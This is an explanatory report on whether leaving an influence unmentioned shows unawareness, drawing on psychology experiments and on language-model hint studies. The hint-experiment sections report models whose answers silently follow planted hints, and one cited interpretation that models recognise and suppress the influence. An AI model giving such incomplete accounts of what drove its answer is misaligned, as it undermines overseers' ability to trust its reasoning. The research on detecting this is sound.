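# Whether failing to mention an influence shows that a person or a language model was unaware of it

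## What an unmentioned influence could mean

When people explain a choice, they sometimes leave out a factor that affected it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do the same. Psychologists have studied these omissions in people for decades, and AI researchers now look for them in models because they hope to oversee a model by reading the reasoning it writes. Researchers in both fields have often concluded from such an omission that the person or model was unaware of the factor. They may be right, but an omission can have other causes, so the conclusion depends on the evidence against those causes.

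Adrian North and colleagues at the University of Leicester drew this inference from a supermarket experiment in the 1990s. They displayed four French and four German wines, matched for price and dryness, under national flags. For two weeks they played French accordion music and German beer-cellar music on alternate days. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Background Music Influences Buying Decisions, Study Finds*, shoppers bought 40 French bottles and 8 German ones on the French-music days, and 12 French and 22 German on the German-music days. Forty-four customers, about half the buyers, answered a questionnaire. Browne (1997), in *Chardonnay Chauvinism*, reported that only six said yes when asked, "Did the type of music playing influence your choice of wine?" North, Hargreaves and McKendrick (1999), in *The influence of in-store music on wine selections*, took the questionnaire to suggest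 that customers were unaware of the music's effect.

### Influence, omission, denial and awareness

A factor influences a response if removing the factor, with all else unchanged, would change the response or its probability. The supermarket researchers applied the same idea by swapping one kind of music for another instead of turning it off. An omission is an account of the response that does not mention the factor, such as a shopper saying "I picked it for the price" without mentioning the music. A denial is a statement that the factor had no effect, such as a shopper answering "no" to the question about music. People easily confuse the two, but they are not equally good evidence, because the first shopper may never have considered the music, while the second had to consider it to answer.

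Awareness of an influence means knowing that the factor affected one's response, not just noticing the factor. For example, a shopper could notice accordion music in a store without realizing that it affected which bottle they chose.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) illustrates the difference between remembering a cue and citing it as a reason. In one experiment, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs, some of them chosen to influence a later answer. For instance, "ocean-moon" was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when naming a detergent. Across eight such cues, the target answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave a pair as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

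When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said that the words had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even these students knew they had been influenced. For each target word, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by an estimate of the number actually influenced, which was the number of cued students who gave the target answer minus the number who would have given it anyway. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words, far more students claimed an influence than could have been influenced, so a student's answer could be a guess whether it was yes or no.

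### Where a decision could escape awareness

"Unaware" also needs an object. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, a critical review of the psychological evidence, distinguish five things that a person making a decision might not know. They start from an older scheme, the lens model, in which someone judges a thing that is out of direct view (the criterion, such as a disease) by way of cues that are in view (the symptoms). Awareness could fail at any of these points:

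- The outcome: a doctor does not take in the feedback on whether a diagnosis was correct, and the feedback affects later decisions anyway.
- The cue's validity: a doctor sees certain symptoms without knowing that they predict an illness.
- The cue: a diner does not register where on the menu a dish stood, though its position affected the order.
- The use of the cue: a doctor sees the features on a mammogram but is mistaken about how they enter into the diagnosis.
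- The choice itself: a lawyer rejects a potential juror because of an unconscious judgement that the juror is racially biased.

A shopper who never heard the accordion was unaware of the cue. A shopper who heard it but did not connect it with the wine was unaware that it had influenced their choice. If Nisbett and Wilson were right, the students given word pairs were also unaware of an influence in this second sense. Newell and Shanks point out that anyone unaware of a cue must also be unaware of its influence. But a person can notice a cue without realizing that it influenced them, so showing that a shopper noticed the music does not settle whether they knew it had affected their choice.

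The menu case shows how easily evidence of an influence can be taken as evidence about awareness. In *Nudge to nobesity II*, Dayan and Bar-Hillel (2011) alternated two versions of a menu in a Tel Aviv café over 30 days. Items drew about 55% of their orders when at either end of their list and 45% when in the middle. The waiters noted the orders discreetly and nobody interviewed the customers, so the result is good evidence that position affected orders but does not show whether customers knew this. Newell and Shanks are right to say only that a diner "might be" unaware of the influence.

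### The thesis that made silence look telling

Nisbett and Wilson argued from their own studies and many earlier ones that people often cannot report accurately how particular stimuli affected their judgements and choices. When people explain themselves, they may apply a ready-made theory about what usually causes what, rather than consult any memory of the process. For example, they may say they picked a detergent because it was familiar, since they assume that people pick detergent brands for familiarity. On this view, even correct reports are correct because the theory happens to fit the case.

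If explanations arise that way, a speaker who leaves out a factor seems not to have known about its influence. The speaker had no inner record to consult, and the theory behind the explanation did not include that factor. Some of the evidence comes from the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other bystanders are present. They asked their subjects about this subtly, bluntly and in every other way they could think of, but the subjects kept saying that the other bystanders had made no difference.

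Nisbett and Wilson claimed that people explain their own behaviour hardly better than an outside observer would, but Newell and Shanks cite later experiments in which people did better than observers. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues report five studies in which participants chose between options that differed in several respects, such as homes or films, and then said how they had chosen. The researchers fitted computational models to the choices and compared the results with the self-reports. Accuracy varied a good deal but was often high, and it exceeded both what a sample of decision scientists had predicted and what informed observers achieved.

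Nisbett and Wilson said they had picked situations for their 1977 demonstrations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, so the demonstrations were not a random sample of human decisions. Their own guesses about which stimuli would matter turned out no better than their subjects'. People are evidently sometimes right about an influence and sometimes wrong, so a general thesis does not settle which happened in a particular case.

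### Other explanations of silence

The music may have had no effect on the 38 supermarket customers who did not say yes, in which case there was nothing for them to be aware of. *In-store selection of wine* (2003) reports a repeat of the experiment in a wine store with 435 visitors, which found no significant effect of the music. This weakens the Leicester result but does not refute it, because visitors to a specialist shop may arrive with firmer plans than supermarket customers.

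Even if the Leicester effect was real, it may not have affected every buyer. French wine made up 83% of the bottles sold on the French-music days and 35% on the others. If no one bought against the music, the 48-point difference is the share of bottles whose country of origin depended on the music. Roughly half the bottles would have come from the same country either way, and their buyers could have correctly answered "no".

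A customer may also have been describing a different but real cause. The Leicester group supposed that music works by triggering associations. Suppose the accordion made a shopper think of France, and the shopper then felt like having something French with dinner and bought it. "I felt like something French" would be a true account of what caused the choice. Psychologists call that feeling the proximal cause, because it acts at the moment of choice, and the music a distal cause, because it acts earlier and only through the proximal one. Nisbett and Wilson conceded something similar about their own experiments, that the factor they manipulated may often have been necessary but not sufficient, and that the subjects may have been right that something else mattered more.

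A person may also leave out an influence because of how or when they were asked. "Why did you choose this wine?" invites one or two reasons, and a shopper who was half aware of the music might not mention it without a prompt. The shopper may also have had a passing thought about the music at the shelf and forgotten it by the time someone hands over a questionnaire. Dewey's *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious* reviews a 2023 book by the psychologists Newell and Shanks, whose explanations for failed reports include these: the prompt was not specific enough, the person could have reported the process at first but then forgot it, or the person was biased against answering at all.

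The remaining explanations suppose that the shopper knew the music had an influence. Someone who knows that the music decided the choice between two similar bottles may think it too trivial to mention compared with the price and the dinner guests. Or the shopper may be too embarrassed to admit choosing a Riesling because of beer-hall music. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers favoured whichever item lay furthest to the right and denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish.

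### Four criteria for a test of awareness

An awareness test is any measure researchers use to decide whether someone knew of an influence, such as an interview, a recognition question or a bet. Newell and Shanks set four criteria for a good one. Reliability means that the answers should not depend on things that had no effect on the behaviour, such as a wish to please the experimenter or to look sensible. Relevance, earlier called the information criterion, means asking only about information that bore on the behaviour. Immediacy means asking during the choice, if that does not disturb it, or as soon as possible afterwards. Sensitivity means asking under the best conditions for retrieving the knowledge, ideally with the cues that guided the behaviour still present. In the supermarket, that would mean stopping shoppers at the shelf, with the accordion still playing, and asking whether thoughts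 of France had affected their decision.

Each criterion guards a particular premise of the inference.

| Premise | What silence may mean if the premise is false | Criterion that protects it |
|---|---|---|
| The factor influenced this response | There was nothing to know | None of the four |
| The question concerned the information that drove the choice | The speaker truthfully named another cause | Relevance |
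| The test could have detected the knowledge | The speaker knew, and the question did not bring it out | Sensitivity |
| The speaker had not forgotten, and held nothing back | The knowledge faded, seemed unimportant or was awkward to admit | Immediacy for forgetting, reliability for withholding |
| The null result means something | The answers were too few or too noisy to show knowledge that was there | Reliability, in part |

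The first row has no criterion because all four criteria concern how awareness is measured. Only an experiment on the behaviour itself can show that the music affected which wine people bought, however good the questionnaire is. Newell and Shanks maintain that the four criteria are demanding but can be met by using ordinary methods more carefully, and that many studies claiming unconscious influence fail several of them.

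### Language models and hint experiments

A language model continues a piece of text, the prompt, one word or word-fragment at a time, using patterns it learned from an enormous body of writing. Many models write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they give a final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model typically writes that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, which is 13, then adds the three sides and answers 30 cm.

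If the prompt also contains a false line, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may copy the wrong sum, answer 32 and never mention where the figure came from. The added line is a hint, meaning text or formatting that points towards one answer. Hint experiments test the effect of such hints on a large scale. Researchers ask the model a question without the hint and then with it. If the answer changes to the one hinted at, they count the model as influenced and search its text for an acknowledgement. The hint is much like the music in the supermarket, and the chain of thought takes the place of the questionnaire, except that nobody has asked the model about the hint, so leaving it out is an omission rather than a denial.

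Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested twelve openly available models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. One kind of hint appealed to the user's own opinion, and another to hidden information about how the answer would be graded. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 runs. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model.

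The number of omissions a researcher finds depends heavily on which text they read. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) reports a similar gap for the model Qwen3-8B. When the hint drove the answer, the full output acknowledged it in 90.9–93.3% of cases and the final answer alone in 24.4–40.9%. Young takes the gap as a sign that models recognise the influence and suppress it in what they present. But the gap may also arise because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, including the hint. Either way, someone who read only the final answers would have classed as unaware many models that had discussed the hint in their reasoning. Some omissions are also legitimate. Barez and colleagues, who warn against taking chains of thought at face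 value, hold that a faithful account must include the critical causes but need not put every internal step into words.

The acknowledgement figures for Qwen3-8B include cases in which the model discussed the hint without treating it as decisive, which is closer to noticing an influence than to knowing its effect. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) separates the two by counting a chain of thought only if the text reports a decision to use the cue, whereas the usual check is whether the text mentions the cue.

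In this report, a model is "aware" of a fact if the information is available for it to report and use in further reasoning. This is a functional definition and makes no claim about the model's inner life. According to Dewey, Newell and Shanks apply a similar standard to people, counting a mental process as conscious when the person can report it. This is a version of what philosophers call access consciousness, and it leaves aside what the process feels like, if anything. A model is therefore aware of a hint's influence if it can draw on the fact that the hint changed its answer, whether or not it has written that fact down.

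## Establishing that the influence was real

Someone who doesn't mention a factor that had no effect on them has reported correctly. But if the accordion music swayed a supermarket shopper without their knowing, they would give the same answers as a shopper it didn't affect.

According to Newell and Shanks, a claim of unconscious influence needs evidence both that a factor affected behaviour and that the person's report shows no knowledge of it. Without the first finding, the second can't show unconscious influence. Research on priming shows how hard the first can be to establish. Priming means exposing people to a word, image or idea, expecting it to change their later behaviour without their realising it. Psychologists reported many such effects from the 1990s on, some of them startling. Scientific American's *What's Next for Psychology's Embattled Field of Social Priming*, in its account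 of how doubts began, quotes the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman, who wrote of the best-known studies in 2011 that "Disbelief is not an option".

### Words about old age and a slower walk

Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996), in *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, gave students at New York University what looked like a language test. Each of its 30 items had five jumbled words, and the student had to make a sentence from four of them. One group's items included words that Americans associate with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo", "retired" and "wrinkle", but none that referred to slowness. The other group's items had unrelated words instead, such as "thirsty" and "clean". Afterwards the experimenter told the student that the elevator was down the hall. A colleague sat in the corridor, apparently waiting to see a professor, and used a hidden stopwatch to time the student over the first 9.75 metres.

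Thirty students took part, and then another thirty in an exact repeat. Those who had unscrambled the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, against 7.30 for the others. In the repeat, the times were 8.20 and 7.23 seconds. Both differences were statistically significant and very large for so slight a cause. Psychologists often express such differences as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and conventionally call 0.8 large. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), an analysis on a blog about the credibility of psychological research, puts these two effects at 1.04 and 0.79.

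Bargh and colleagues asked the students informally whether the words might have affected them, and nobody thought so. They also questioned a separate group of 19 students straight after the language test. Only one saw any connection between the words and old age, and that student could not say how the words might have changed anyone's behaviour. The researchers concluded that the effect on walking speed was nonconscious.

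The "one in nineteen" figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some of the 19 had received the neutral words and had no connection to notice. The article also describes no timed walk for this group, so their answers concerned an influence that may not have occurred. These are faults in the awareness test, but whether the words slowed anyone down is a more basic question. If they did not, every student who denied an effect was correct.

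### The replication in Brussels

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment with 120 students in Brussels. They distrusted the hand-held stopwatch and replaced it with two hidden infrared sensors, the same 9.75 metres apart. They also worried that the person giving the language test might have known which students had the old-age words and treated them differently. According to the 1996 article, the experimenter guarded against this by packing the tests in advance and picking packets at random. But the Brussels team found that a glance at the test sheet revealed which version it was, so they had students take their own sheets out of an envelope. They also timed the students on the way in, to allow for differences in their ordinary walking pace.

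The students given old-age words walked the distance in 6.27 seconds and the others in 6.39. The difference was well within what chance could produce, and it was in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

The team then tested whether an experimenter's expectations could produce the original result. They recruited ten new experimenters, each of whom tested five students. In an hour-long briefing, the team told half the experimenters that students with the old-age words would walk more slowly, and the other half that they would walk faster. Each experimenter's first "student" was an accomplice who behaved as predicted. This time the experimenters could easily see who had which words. They timed the students with stopwatches while the sensors recorded the true times.

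| What experimenters expected of students with old-age words | Timing method | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slower walk | Infrared | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| A slower walk | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| A faster walk | Infrared | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| A faster walk | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

When experimenters expected slowness, the students who had read old-age words really did walk more slowly. When they expected speed, the stopwatches showed a speed-up that the sensors did not. The experimenters' beliefs also seem to have affected students regardless of which words they had read. Students tested by someone expecting slowness took 6.75 seconds on average, against 6.04 for the rest, a larger difference than the words produced. Doyen and colleagues think the words had some effect too, because students who had read old-age words walked no faster than the others even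 when experimenters expected them to. That reading is tentative, since the study had only 50 students across four conditions.

In the first experiment, only four of the students who had read old-age words, about 7%, said when asked that the sentences had to do with old people. The researchers also showed all the students pictures of an athletic person, an Arab person, a disabled person and an old person, and had them pick one. The students who had read old-age words chose the old person more often than chance would predict, and the others showed no preference. So the students who had read old-age words had taken in more about them than they reported.

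In this experiment, 96% of participants said they could see no link between the language test and how they had walked. The sensors had found no effect, so as far as anyone can tell, these participants were right. Someone who assumed that the 1996 effect was real would instead have read their answers as evidence of widespread unawareness.

In the second experiment, 95% of the students with old-age words again saw no link. But those who had slowed down rated their walking as slower than usual, so they had some awareness of the behaviour. Because they had slowed down, their denial of a link is harder to explain as an accurate report. However, the experimenter's manner had helped to slow them, and nobody asked them about that.

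John Bargh, the lead author of the 1996 article, replied in a blog post that he later took down, and Replication Index reviews his arguments. He argued that the Brussels test put an old-age word in all 30 items, which might have made the theme conscious and cancelled the effect. The list printed in the 1996 article has 28 such words for its own 30 items, so the difference is slight. He also argued that Belgians might not associate old age with slowness. The Brussels team had surveyed 80 people to choose words that suited local ideas of old age, which partly answers this objection. Bargh's argument that his experimenter had not known who received which words was stronger. If so, the experimenter's expectations are a less likely explanation of the 1996 result, but this doesn't change the null result in Brussels.

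A team led by Ap Dijksterhuis had also failed to find a significant effect in 1998. They compared the same two kinds of words and found effects of only 0.25 and 0.29, in a paper better known for a different finding. FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records another failure from 2011, though another study that year clearly succeeded, with an effect of 0.70. Replication Index pooled 15 tests from 12 studies, corrected for selective publication, and estimated the effect at 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. If the true effect were 0.42, a study of 30 people would have about a 20% chance of reaching significance, and two in a row would do so about 4% of the time. Bargh's two results would then have been lucky, unless something peculiar to the original set-up had enlarged the effect.

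### Professors and soccer hooligans

In 1998, Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported that students who first thought about a typical professor did 13% better on a trivia quiz than students who had thought about soccer hooligans.

Shanks, Newell and colleagues (2013), in *Priming Intelligent Behavior*, set out to test whether people were really unaware that thinking about professors had influenced them, using more sensitive questions than earlier researchers had. They could not test this because they could not produce the influence. In nine experiments with 475 participants, thinking about professors gave no reliable advantage. The largest experiment closely followed the original method, with 50 people in each group, and the groups scored 40.5% and 39.6%. It had a 99% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.8, and the original experiments had reported effect sizes between 0.83 and 1.35.

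A null result could mean that the quiz was unable to detect a change. Shanks and colleagues checked this by paying some participants 20 pence for each right answer. Paid participants scored 44.5% and unpaid ones 38.6%, so effort could raise scores even though priming with professors did not. They also calculated that the combined data were about 12 times as probable if there was no priming effect as if there was one.

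Some participants nevertheless told the researchers that the first task might have influenced their score. Some of them had written about hooligans and felt that this had helped them concentrate. Since there was no sign of an effect, the participants who reported an influence were probably mistaken, and those who mentioned nothing were probably right. A researcher who assumed the effect was real would have classified those who mentioned nothing as unaware of it.

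A much larger test followed in 2018, when 40 laboratories ran the same procedure for a *Registered Replication Report*. The original researchers had helped develop the procedure. The main analysis covered 4,493 participants at the 23 laboratories that met every condition. The two groups differed by 0.14%, or less than a twentieth of one question on the 30-question quiz. According to the *Registered Replication Report*, Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg had already found a smaller effect of 2–3% in two unpublished replications of their own, and only in men. The 40 laboratories found no such difference between the sexes.

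### The case for an average effect

Defenders of priming reply that a few famous failures are weak evidence against a literature of hundreds of experiments. Their best support is *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which combined 351 studies that compared a prime with a neutral control and found an average effect of 0.37. *On Priming Action*, an earlier meta-analysis by Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, found about the same effect across 133 studies. In the larger analysis, the effect appeared for primes as different as money, religion and social stereotypes. It also appeared in unpublished reports, at 0.26 compared with 0.39 in published work, which is evidence against the view that journals created the whole effect by rejecting failed studies.

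Averages of this kind may reproduce the bias of the studies that go into them. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) argues in response to this defence that if researchers run many small experiments and publish mainly the ones that work, the literature will show an effect even where none exists. Dai and colleagues knew of this objection and applied several corrections, which gave very different results.

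| How the average was calculated | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.37 |
| Corrected for small studies reporting larger effects, two versions | 0.15 and 0.29 |
| Severe selection for significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
| Severe selection for significant results in the predicted direction only | 0.03 |
| Significant results 10,000 times likelier to be published | 0.14 |
| Preregistered studies only (13 effects) | 0.02 |

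The important difference between the third and fourth rows is whether a researcher who found a significant effect in the "wrong" direction would have published it. Dai and colleagues think so, because their collection contains negative effects as well as positive ones. This is a reasonable argument, since some priming researchers did publish reversals and built theories to explain when a prime should backfire. Still, most experiments tested a prediction about direction, and a result that contradicted it must often have been harder to publish than one that agreed. We can't tell from the published studies how many such results were left unpublished, so the studies are compatible with both an average near 0.3 and an average near zero.

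Preregistered studies avoid much of this difficulty, because researchers commit to a method and analysis before they see any data. Dai and colleagues are right that 13 effects are too few to settle the matter. They add that most of these studies were replications, that replicators can also make choices that favour the result they expect, and that a failure to replicate may be easier to publish than a success.

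*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) covers 70 close replications of 49 priming findings. Twelve of the 18 replications that included one of the original researchers succeeded, with an average effect of 0.40. None of the 52 replications by independent teams succeeded, and their average effect was 0.002, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.03.

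Fine details of procedure that only the original researchers know how to get right probably don't fully explain the failed replications, since at least a few of 52 independent teams should have got them right by accident. And an effect that nobody else can produce is poor evidence about what influences people outside the original laboratory, such as shoppers or jurors. Mac Giolla and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof has moved back to priming's advocates, which seems fair. Their figures do not cover the many primes that nobody has tried to replicate, or the well-known finding that people recognise "doctor" faster after reading "nurse".

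The disagreement over priming continues. Replication Index's *Experimental Social Psychology is Not a True Science* (2026) notes that a 2025 article by Iso-Ahola still cites the work of Weingarten and colleagues in priming's defence. It also concedes that failed replications cannot prove that no such effects exist. By August 2026, Replication Index was saying that the classic experiments had faded from the research frontier and that the original researchers had produced no convincing new evidence. At least in the walking-speed and professor experiments, no influence has been established, so participants' denials should not count as examples of unconscious influence.

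### Rerunning a model without the information

Psychologists cannot erase a person's memory of an experiment and repeat it without the suspected influence, so they have to compare groups. Even a solid difference between groups does not show which individuals were influenced. A language model is easier to test because researchers can ask it the same question again in a blank conversation, leaving out one piece of information. This removal test can be applied to a single answer.

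Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, give a precise version. They consider questions that come with added information, such as a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage or the output of a search tool. Each piece of information *s* points to a known answer, *a*ₛ. The researchers first run the model with everything present and record its answer, *a*. They then remove *s*, keep all else the same, run the model four more times, and count how many of the new answers match *a*ₛ. With *c* for that count, the possible results are:

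- Influential: *a* matches *a*ₛ, and *c* is 0 or 1.
- Non-influential: *a* does not match *a*ₛ, or *c* is 3 or 4.
- Unscored: *a* matches *a*ₛ, and *c* is 2.

The general definition allows any number of reruns *N*, with a lower threshold *L* and an upper threshold *U*. The information is influential if *a* matches *a*ₛ and *c* ≤ *L*, and non-influential if *a* does not match *a*ₛ or *c* ≥ *U*. Zhou and colleagues chose *N* = 4, *L* = 1 and *U* = 3.

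Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds, "I think it's Sydney." The model answers Sydney. When rerun four times without the suggestion, it answers Canberra three times and Sydney once. Only one rerun matches the original answer, so the suggestion was influential. If two reruns had said Sydney, the case would be too unclear to score. Now suppose another user suggests Canberra, the model agrees, and all four reruns also say Canberra. That suggestion was non-influential. A model that does not mention it has reported correctly, and Zhou and colleagues score it as correct. A model that credits the user has made a false attribution.

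### Why one changed answer may be chance

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, favouring the more probable ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Imagine a model that says Sydney 30% of the time and Canberra 70% of the time, whether or not a user suggests Sydney. The suggestion has no influence, but a researcher who runs the model once with it and once without has a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) of getting Sydney with the suggestion and Canberra without it. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that the suggestion changed the answer and, if the model's reasoning did not mention the suggestion, that the model had omitted an influence.

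Young's hint experiments relied on single runs of this kind. If the models were sampling at random, some of the answers that Young counted as influenced would have changed even without the hint, and in those cases the models would have had no influence to mention.

Using four reruns helps more in some cases than in others. If a model gives the suggested answer with probability *p* whether or not the suggestion is present, the definition above will wrongly label the suggestion influential with probability *p* × [(1 − *p*)⁴ + 4*p*(1 − *p*)³]. The first factor is the chance that the model gives the suggested answer in the original run, and the bracketed factor is the chance that it does so in at most one rerun.

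| How often the model gives the suggested answer anyway | False "influential" label with one rerun | With four reruns |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 30% | 21% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 16% |
| 70% | 21% | 6% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.3% |

The extra reruns without the suggestion are very useful when the model would usually have given the suggested answer anyway. They hardly help when it gives that answer only occasionally, because the test still relies on a single run with the suggestion, and that may have been one of the few runs in which the model would have answered Sydney anyway. Repeating the run with the suggestion fixes this. In the 30% example, if the suggestion has no effect, the chance of getting Sydney four times out of four with it and at most once in four without it is about half of 1%.

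This problem matters less when suggestions have strong effects. If a suggestion raises the chance of an answer from 10% to 90%, the test will label it influential about 85% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also had annotators examine 100 cases in which a model's statement about what it had relied on disagreed with the test, and they questioned only 8 of the labels. This suggests that obvious mistakes are rare, but it is weaker evidence about errors due to chance, since nobody can tell from one answer how often the model would have given it.

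### What the removal test misses

A factor can influence an answer by making it more probable, but the thresholds often miss this kind of influence. Suppose a suggestion raises the chance of Sydney from 40% to near certainty. There is an 18% chance that three or more of the four reruns without the suggestion will still say Sydney, in which case the test would classify the suggestion as non-influential. There is also a 35% chance that exactly two will, which would leave it unscored. The test would therefore detect this influence less than half the time.

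The definition also counts only changes towards the suggested answer. A user's wrong suggestion might lead a model to check its facts and avoid an error it would otherwise have made. The suggestion would have changed the answer, but the definition would class it as non-influential because the new answer does not match the suggestion.

Two pieces of information can also hide each other's effect. Suppose a user suggests Sydney, a search result gives the same answer, and either would have been enough to persuade the model. Removing only one doesn't change the model's answer, because the other is still there. Both therefore seem to have had no influence when tested one at a time, even though the model would have said Canberra if it had seen neither. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing pieces of information that pointed to different answers. In ordinary use, sources often agree,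 so a researcher would have to remove them together as well as separately.

Finally, a hint may reinforce an answer that the model would have given anyway. A model that knows the capital of Australia may still rely on a user's correct suggestion, for instance by accepting it without working through the question. The model answers Canberra in every rerun, so the suggestion counts as non-influential. Zhou and colleagues say that this label means only that they measured no change in the answer, and that the model may still have relied on the information internally. A model that doesn't mention such a hint may therefore have omitted part of how it reached its answer, even though the hint didn't change that answer.

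## Asking about the information that drove the choice

A researcher who has shown that a factor influenced people still has to decide what to ask them about it. People can produce the behaviour the researcher expects by a method the researcher never thought of. They will then fail a question about the method the researcher had in mind, even if they know exactly what they were doing.

*Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) reviewed experiments that seemed to show people learning without awareness. It proposed the information criterion, which Newell and Shanks later called relevance. Under this criterion, a researcher must establish that the awareness test covers the information that actually influenced people's behaviour before concluding that they were unaware of it.

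Suppose an experimenter builds a rule into a task so that anyone who learns it will do better. The participants improve but cannot state the rule, so the experimenter concludes that they learned it unconsciously. The participants may instead have noticed a simpler pattern that gives the right response often enough to explain the improvement. If a participant reports that pattern, they have correctly explained their own success, but the experimenter will mark the answer wrong and count them as unaware.

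In 1987, Pawel Lewicki and colleagues had people find a digit 6 on a screen divided into four quadrants and press the matching button as fast as they could. The trials came in sets of seven, and the digit's quadrants on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 together determined its quadrant on trial 7. Over thousands of sets, people got faster on the seventh trial, and they slowed down when the researchers changed the rule. None of them could describe a full sequence. But Shanks and St. John point out that people didn't need to know a full sequence to get faster. If the 6 was in quadrant A on the sixth trial, it was twice as likely to appear next in A or D as in B or C. Lewicki's team would not have credited someone who had noticed only this. The study therefore doesn't prove that the learning was unconscious, though the objection doesn't show that anyone had noticed the pattern.

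### Approval for plural nouns

In the 1950s, Joel Greenspoon and other psychologists asked people to say whatever words came to mind. Whenever someone said a plural noun, for example, the experimenter murmured "umhmm". People began to use more plural nouns, but they seemed unable to say what the experimenter was rewarding.

In 1961 Don Dulany found that the participants had thought "umhmm" meant they should stay in the same category as their previous word. They were wrong, but the theory still led them to say more plurals. Someone who says "emeralds", hears "umhmm" and sticks to gemstones will probably say "rubies" next, which is another plural. Someone who changes the subject is less likely to say one. Each new plural gets another "umhmm", which seems to confirm the mistaken theory. Psychologists call this a correlated hypothesis, a belief that differs from the experimenter's rule but leads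 to much the same behaviour.

Dulany's participants were wrong about what the experimenter wanted, but they knew they were staying in a category because doing so seemed to bring approval. A researcher who asked only about plurals would not have learned that they knew this.

A correlated hypothesis is easy to invent after the fact. In a 1991 experiment by Frode Svartdal, people heard a series of clicks and pressed a button the same number of times. He told them that feedback depended on matching the number, but it depended on how fast they pressed. Their speed changed in the direction he rewarded, and their answers to a questionnaire showed no sign that they knew speed mattered. Shanks and St. John suggest that they might have learned to rest their hand in a position that happened to help them press at the right speed. They admit that this criticism is post hoc, and they cite no participant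 who reported learning this. Dulany's objection is much stronger because he had evidence that people held the hypothesis. If a conceivable alternative were enough to dismiss a result, no experiment could show an unconscious influence.

Researchers can use a control group to test whether people learned something other than what they were asked about. In one experiment, a signal appeared in one of four places and people pressed the matching key. The places followed a repeating sequence of ten: D, B, C, A, C, B, D, C, B, A. Even people who reported no knowledge of the sequence improved more than a group whose signals came at random, so they seemed to have learned it unconsciously. But B and C each come up three times in the sequence, and A and D only twice. Shanks and others gave another group signals with those same frequencies but no repeating order. The people who reported no knowledge of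 the sequence had improved no more than this group, so most or all of their gain probably came from learning which places were common, which nobody had asked them about.

In other experiments, participants have little to learn besides what the researchers ask about. Peter Lovibond showed people two kinds of picture, pairing one with an electric shock, and had them continually adjust a pointer to show how strongly they expected a shock. Some participants never learned to associate the right picture with the shock, and their skin responses to the two pictures did not differ either. If their skin had reacted more to the picture that came before the shock, Lovibond would have had good evidence of unconscious learning. So researchers can meet the information criterion, at least when what participants have to learn is simple.

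### Letter strings from an artificial grammar

Arthur Reber's work on artificial grammars, which began in 1967, is a harder case. His grammar was a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Any route from the start to an exit spelled a legal string, such as MVT or MTTTVT. People memorised some of these strings, then judged whether each of 44 new strings fitted the rules. They got 79% right, well above chance, but could not state the rules. Reber concluded that they had absorbed the grammar unconsciously.

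Participants may have remembered parts of the strings. A person who has seen many legal strings will find some pairs of letters familiar and others odd, and can reject a new string because it contains an odd pair. Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau tested this in 1990 with two kinds of illegal string. One kind contained pairs that the grammar never produces, and the other contained only legal pairs but in an illegal order. People who relied on pairs should catch the first kind and miss most of the second. On a scale where zero means guessing, participants scored 22 for illegal pairs and 7 for illegal orders. They were also good at recognising which pairs they had seen, so they had conscious access to much of the knowledge they needed.

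In a second experiment from 1990, Emile Servan-Schreiber and John Anderson used longer chunks of letters. Participants wrongly accepted 50% of the strings with familiar chunks in an illegal order, but only 26% of those that broke up a chunk. Others have argued that people also compare a new string with whole strings they remember. Such comparisons would be no better evidence of unconscious learning, since the experimenter had told participants to memorise the strings.

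When Reber and Rhianon Allen asked participants to justify their decisions, the participants gave reasons for 821 of 2,000. They most often mentioned pairs of letters, especially the opening pair. This supports the idea that they knew what they were using, but they gave no reason for the other 1,179 decisions. Some of these were presumably guesses, and others may have rested on knowledge that participants could not put into words.

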